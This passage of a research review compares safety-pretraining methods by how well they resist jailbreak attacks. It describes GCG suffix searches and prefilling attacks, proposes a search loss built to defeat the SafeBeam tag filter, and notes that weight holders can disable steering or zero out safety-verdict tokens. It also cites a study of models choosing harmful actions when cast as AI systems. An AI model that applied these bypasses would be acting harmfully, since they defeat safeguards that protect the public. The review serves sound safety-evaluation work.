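This is still the closest of the six studies to a worst-case test of harmful continuations from base models, since it ran a gradient search on models without instruction tuning. But the paper doesn't report the number of GCG steps, the scorer, or the success rate without a suffix. A base model has few refusals to overcome, so it might have complied with many of the requests without a suffix. The paper also doesn't say whether steering was on when the search computed its gradients. If it wasn't, the suffixes were optimized for a different model from the one tested. Anyone who downloads the weights can also leave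 steering off, which returns the success rate to about 80 percent.

### Safety pretraining with and without SafeBeam

Maini and colleagues combined several data interventions with SafeBeam, the decoding method that uses their warning tag. They tested each model on completion-style prompts after pretraining, and on harmful requests at two later stages. The table shows attack success rates.

| Stage | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
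|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After instruction tuning | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After further training on school mathematics | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

The paper describes the standard base model's rate as four times that of the safety-pretrained one, but this comparison includes SafeBeam. The data changes alone lowered the rate by about a third. More than half of the total drop came from SafeBeam, a decoding method that a person with the weights doesn't have to use. The paper also calls the increase after mathematics training, shown in the last row, marginal, but without SafeBeam the rate rose from 0.7 to 23.0 percent.

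SafeBeam depends on the tag, which the researchers inserted at random positions in harmful passages, making up 5 percent of the sequence. The model therefore learns to expect the tag near harmful text. SafeBeam then generates several candidate texts in parallel:

1. It extends each candidate with several likely next tokens.
2. For each extended candidate, it calculates the probability that the tag would come next.
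3. It discards the half with the highest tag probabilities.
4. Of the remaining candidates, it keeps the most probable ones and returns to step 1.

The rule in step 3 compares candidates only with each other. Suppose four candidates have tag probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.40 and 0.70. SafeBeam discards the last two, as intended. If a bad prompt raises these to 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, SafeBeam still keeps two, although all four are probably harmful. It could therefore work well on ordinary prompts but fail on a prompt that leaves few harmless ways to continue. Sam and colleagues describe another safeguard that ends generation if the model writes the tag itself.

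The comparison with and without SafeBeam also changes both the use of the tag and the decoding method, because the results without SafeBeam come from random sampling. Beam search favors highly probable text, which might be less harmful even without the tag. Running an ordinary beam search on the same model would show how much the tag contributes.

The tag seems to work better when the model learns it early. After the mathematics training, attacks succeeded about 8 percent of the time against the model that had seen tags throughout pretraining, compared with about 30 percent for one that had seen them only during instruction tuning. But Maini and colleagues measured both rates on fixed requests and did not search for bad prompts at any stage, so the study doesn't show which model would do better in the worst case.

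### Pretraining on safe data alone

Both safety-pretraining studies found, using different comparisons, that removing harmful text isn't enough. Maini and colleagues trained one model on raw web data and another only on documents with the safest score. After instruction tuning and mathematics training, the attack success rate was 38.8 percent for the raw-data model and 43.8 percent for the safe-data model. Adding rephrased harmful text to the safe data lowered the rate to 33.6 percent, and also adding refusals lowered it to 25.1 percent. Maini and colleagues credit moral education with the largest gain, but adding it as the last step lowered the rate only from 25.1 percent to 23.0 percent according to the paper's chart, or 20.0 percent according to its text.

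Sam and colleagues tested the base models directly. Under top-k sampling, the model trained only on safe data was the least safe of four, but the other three were trained on rephrased text and refusals at some point. The result shows that these additions make a base model safer, but it does not show that training on safe data alone is worse than training on raw data.

The researchers' explanation is that a model that has never seen harmful material can't learn how to respond to it. This is plausible for completion-style prompts, because after the opening of a harmful text, a model that has read many warnings has a likely continuation other than more harmful text.

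A model can also work out harmful answers from harmless statements. Li, Tang and colleagues showed this in an invented world of drugs and their effects. They treated a statement that a drug causes a dangerous effect as safe, since patients need to know about side effects. They counted it as unsafe to name a drug when asked for one that causes that effect.

The researchers pretrained models with 135 million parameters, removing all the unsafe statements from one model's data, and then taught every model to refuse unsafe requests. When they wrote the beginning of the answer, the filtered model still completed it correctly for 30.6 percent of unsafe requests. It had apparently learned to reverse the statements left in its data. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought the rate close to zero but lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73.5 to 53.9 percent. The experiment shows how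 filtering can fail, but it doesn't explain why safe data did worse than raw data in the earlier comparison.

### Starting the interventions later

Sam and colleagues trained each of their four models on 600 billion tokens. Three began with safe data and added the interventions after 0, 20 or 60 percent of the tokens, and the fourth used safe data throughout. The table shows which starting time gave the safest model in each test.

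| Test | Top-k sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, fixed harmful openings | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Instruction-tuned, fixed harmful requests | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on mathematics | 20% | 0% |
| GCG | No noticeable difference | 20% or 60% |

GCG changes the ranking of starting times under both decoding methods. Under top-k sampling, the advantage of a later start disappears. Under SafeBeam, starting at 0 percent is best for fixed requests, but a later start is best under attack. Sam and colleagues call the GCG result surprising. A developer who chose a starting time based on the fixed requests would choose the wrong one for resisting this attack.

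The paper doesn't state which models GCG attacked, but the evidence points strongly to the instruction-tuned ones. It introduces GCG while describing the tests of those models, as a harder version of the standard requests. The search aimed for the single word "Sure," which makes sense for breaking down a refusal but not for making a base model continue a harmful text. The results also refer to refusals. The GCG row therefore isn't a worst-case result for base models, and the two rows above it are the fairest comparison.

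The search ran for 500 steps per suffix, but it probably wasn't the worst case for SafeBeam either. Nothing in the description suggests that the loss included the tag, so a suffix could make "Sure" likely and still lead to text that SafeBeam discards. A search designed for SafeBeam could minimize

−log P(target | request, suffix) + λ × P(tag | request, suffix, target)

with a harmful opening as the target. The second term favors suffixes after which the model doesn't expect the tag. Without such a test, we can't tell whether a later start makes SafeBeam harder to defeat or only protects against a search that ignores it.

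The starting time also changes how much intervention data each model sees. The model that started at 0 percent had the interventions for all 600 billion tokens, while the one that started at 60 percent had them for 240 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that more intervention data didn't consistently produce a safer model. The error bands on their main charts cover repeated sampling from the same models but not the variation from pretraining each model again, so small differences between starting times could be due to chance.

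### Safety judgments inside the text

In Safety Reflection Pretraining, Li, Tang and colleagues split each document into segments of up to 100 words and used a small safety classifier to label each segment safe or unsafe. They put the label directly after the segment and added an end-of-text marker after every unsafe label. The model learns to predict the labels like any other tokens, so when it writes something harmful, it should label the passage unsafe and stop. This works under ordinary decoding, unlike the randomly placed tag.

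On the completion-style prompts from Maini and colleagues, the verdicts lowered the base model's attack success rate from 9.9 to 2.9 percent. This was the only attack on the base models, and it involved no search. Attack success rates are hard to compare across studies. Maini and colleagues reported 44.1 percent for their standard base model, compared with 9.9 percent here, using the same benchmark and a similar architecture. The two models had different training data, and the scoring may have differed too.

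The researchers ran all the stronger attacks on instruction-tuned models. They used GCG with harmful requests from AdvBench and DirectHarm4. In a prefilling attack, they supplied the first 20 characters of a harmful answer and let the model finish it, which puts a chat model in much the same position as a base model given a harmful opening. The table shows how often a judge model classified the answer as complying with the request.

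| Stages with verdicts | GCG, DirectHarm4 | GCG, AdvBench | Prefilled answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 21.2% | 35.7% | 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 22.4% | 60.2% | 65.5% |
| Instruction tuning only | 4.9% | 7.4% | 17.7% |
| Both | 2.9% | 1.6% | 7.5% |

Using verdicts only in pretraining gave no protection. Ordinary instruction tuning apparently taught the model to answer without them, so the base model's advantage on fixed prompts disappeared. The last two rows show what using verdicts in pretraining adds when the later training also uses them. For prefilled answers, the gap is about four standard errors if we treat the 330 requests as independent. The method also had the lowest attack success rates at every model size tested, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters.

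These attacks may not have been the strongest possible. The paper describes GCG as pushing the model toward an agreeable opening, but an attacker could also aim for a false verdict of "safe." In the invented world of drugs, attacks on the model trained with verdicts throughout succeeded 7.6 percent of the time when the answer started with that verdict and 3.6 percent when it started with "The." On questions that needed an extra step of reasoning, the rates were 16.8 and 0.4 percent. A gradient search that included the false verdict in its target might therefore do better than the published one.

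The researchers assume that a company controls the model and offers only paid access to it. The company can mix a few of its own examples into any finetuning data and make every answer begin with a verdict. With both measures, 0 percent of answers were unsafe after training on mathematics and 7.0 percent after training on harmful examples. Without them, the rates were 20.8 and 79.5 percent. Someone with the weights could try setting the probability of the verdict tokens to zero, and might get a base model's harmful continuations without searching for an unusual prompt.

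The same paper includes the GCG test that Maini and colleagues left out. The test targeted SafeLM, their released model after instruction tuning, and scored each answer both by searching for standard refusal phrases and by using the judge model.

| GCG requests and scorer | Standard model | SafeLM |
|---|---|---|
| DirectHarm4, no refusal phrase | 89.9% | 79.5% |
| DirectHarm4, unsafe answer | 21.2% | 24.9% |
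| AdvBench, no refusal phrase | 33.9% | 55.6% |
| AdvBench, unsafe answer | 35.7% | 23.6% |

Which model looks safer depends on the scorer for both sets of requests. Small models often give irrelevant answers, which contain neither a refusal nor any harm, and they sometimes refuse before complying. SafeLM had also trained on about six times as many tokens and had different instruction tuning. This test therefore doesn't establish whether safety pretraining helps against GCG.

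### Searching over weights

We can also treat finetuning as a search, over a model's weights instead of a prompt's tokens. The search budget is the number of training steps and tokens.

O'Brien and colleagues ran a large search of this kind by finetuning their filtered models on text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, which O'Brien and colleagues report is more than ten times what existing post-training defenses withstood.

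A search over weights has a similar echo problem, because the finetuning text supplies the knowledge that the filter removed. If the attack succeeds, the knowledge may have come entirely from the attacker's data. A model that resists the attack is more informative, since its resistance shows that it lacked the knowledge and was slow to acquire it. The finetuning budget is large for an attack but only about 0.05 percent of the 550 billion tokens used in pretraining.

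By contrast, the safety verdicts failed after training on only 330 harmful requests and answers. Finetuning can quickly remove a habit such as refusing or stopping, but replacing missing knowledge takes much more data. The comparison is rough, because one study measured knowledge of biology and the other willingness to comply. Still, it may explain why filtering appears to work well in one study and poorly in others. A model can't supply details about a pathogen that it doesn't know, but it needs very little specialized knowledge to write abuse or a crude plan for fraud.

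Filtering was much less effective when O'Brien and colleagues put the missing facts in the prompt, because the filtered models could use them. This result matters for a model connected to a search engine. As a test of the base model alone, the attack has the usual weakness that the prompt supplies the harm. Neither attack gives a worst-prompt score for harmful continuations, since both results concern what the model knows or can use.

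### Changing what the model reads about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* instead measures how often models choose a harmful action over an acceptable one in scenarios that cast them as an AI system. Adding text about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data lowered the rate of harmful choices from 45 to 9 percent. The effect shrank after post-training but didn't disappear.

Both rates are averages over a fixed set of scenarios, so the comparison isn't adversarial. An adversarial test could search for the story or conversation most likely to bring back the harmful choices, and the mixture explanation of harmful prompts suggests that this might not be difficult. If we treat the two rates as the weights of a badly behaved component, the intervention lowered its odds by a factor of about eight. A single sentence ten times as likely to come from that component as from the rest of the mixture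 would more than cancel this. Real models don't follow the formula exactly, but even after a large drop in the average rate, the prompt needed to produce harmful choices might be only slightly longer than before.

### Where average and worst-case rankings agree

The table compares rankings from ordinary or fixed prompts with rankings from the strongest attack at the same stage.

| Comparison | Average ranking | Worst-case ranking | Do they agree? |
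|---|---|---|---|
| Clean or 10% toxic data, base model | Clean data is safer | GCG finds no clear difference | No clear worst-case ranking |
| The same models with strong steering | Toxic data is safer, but costs more ability | Toxic data is ahead by 1.5 standard errors | Same direction, but could be chance |
| Standard or safety pretraining, base model | Safety pretraining is safer | No search | Missing |
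| Starting time, base model | 20% or 60% is safest with top-k, 0% with SafeBeam | No search | Missing |
| Starting time, instruction-tuned, top-k | 20% or 60% is safest | GCG finds no noticeable difference | Differ |
| Starting time, instruction-tuned, SafeBeam | 0% is safest | 20% or 60% is safest under GCG | Differ |
| Safety verdicts, base model | Verdicts are safer | No search | Missing |
| Safety verdicts at both stages, instruction-tuned | Both models are close to zero on direct requests | Verdicts are much safer under GCG | Only the attack separates them |
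| Standard model or SafeLM, instruction-tuned | Both are close to zero on direct requests | The order under GCG depends on the scorer | No clear ranking |
| Filtering dangerous biology, base model | Filtered models know less | Filtered models resist long finetuning but can use facts in the prompt | Agree on knowledge; missing for harmful continuations |
| Adding text about well-behaved AI, base model | Added text is safer | No search | Missing |
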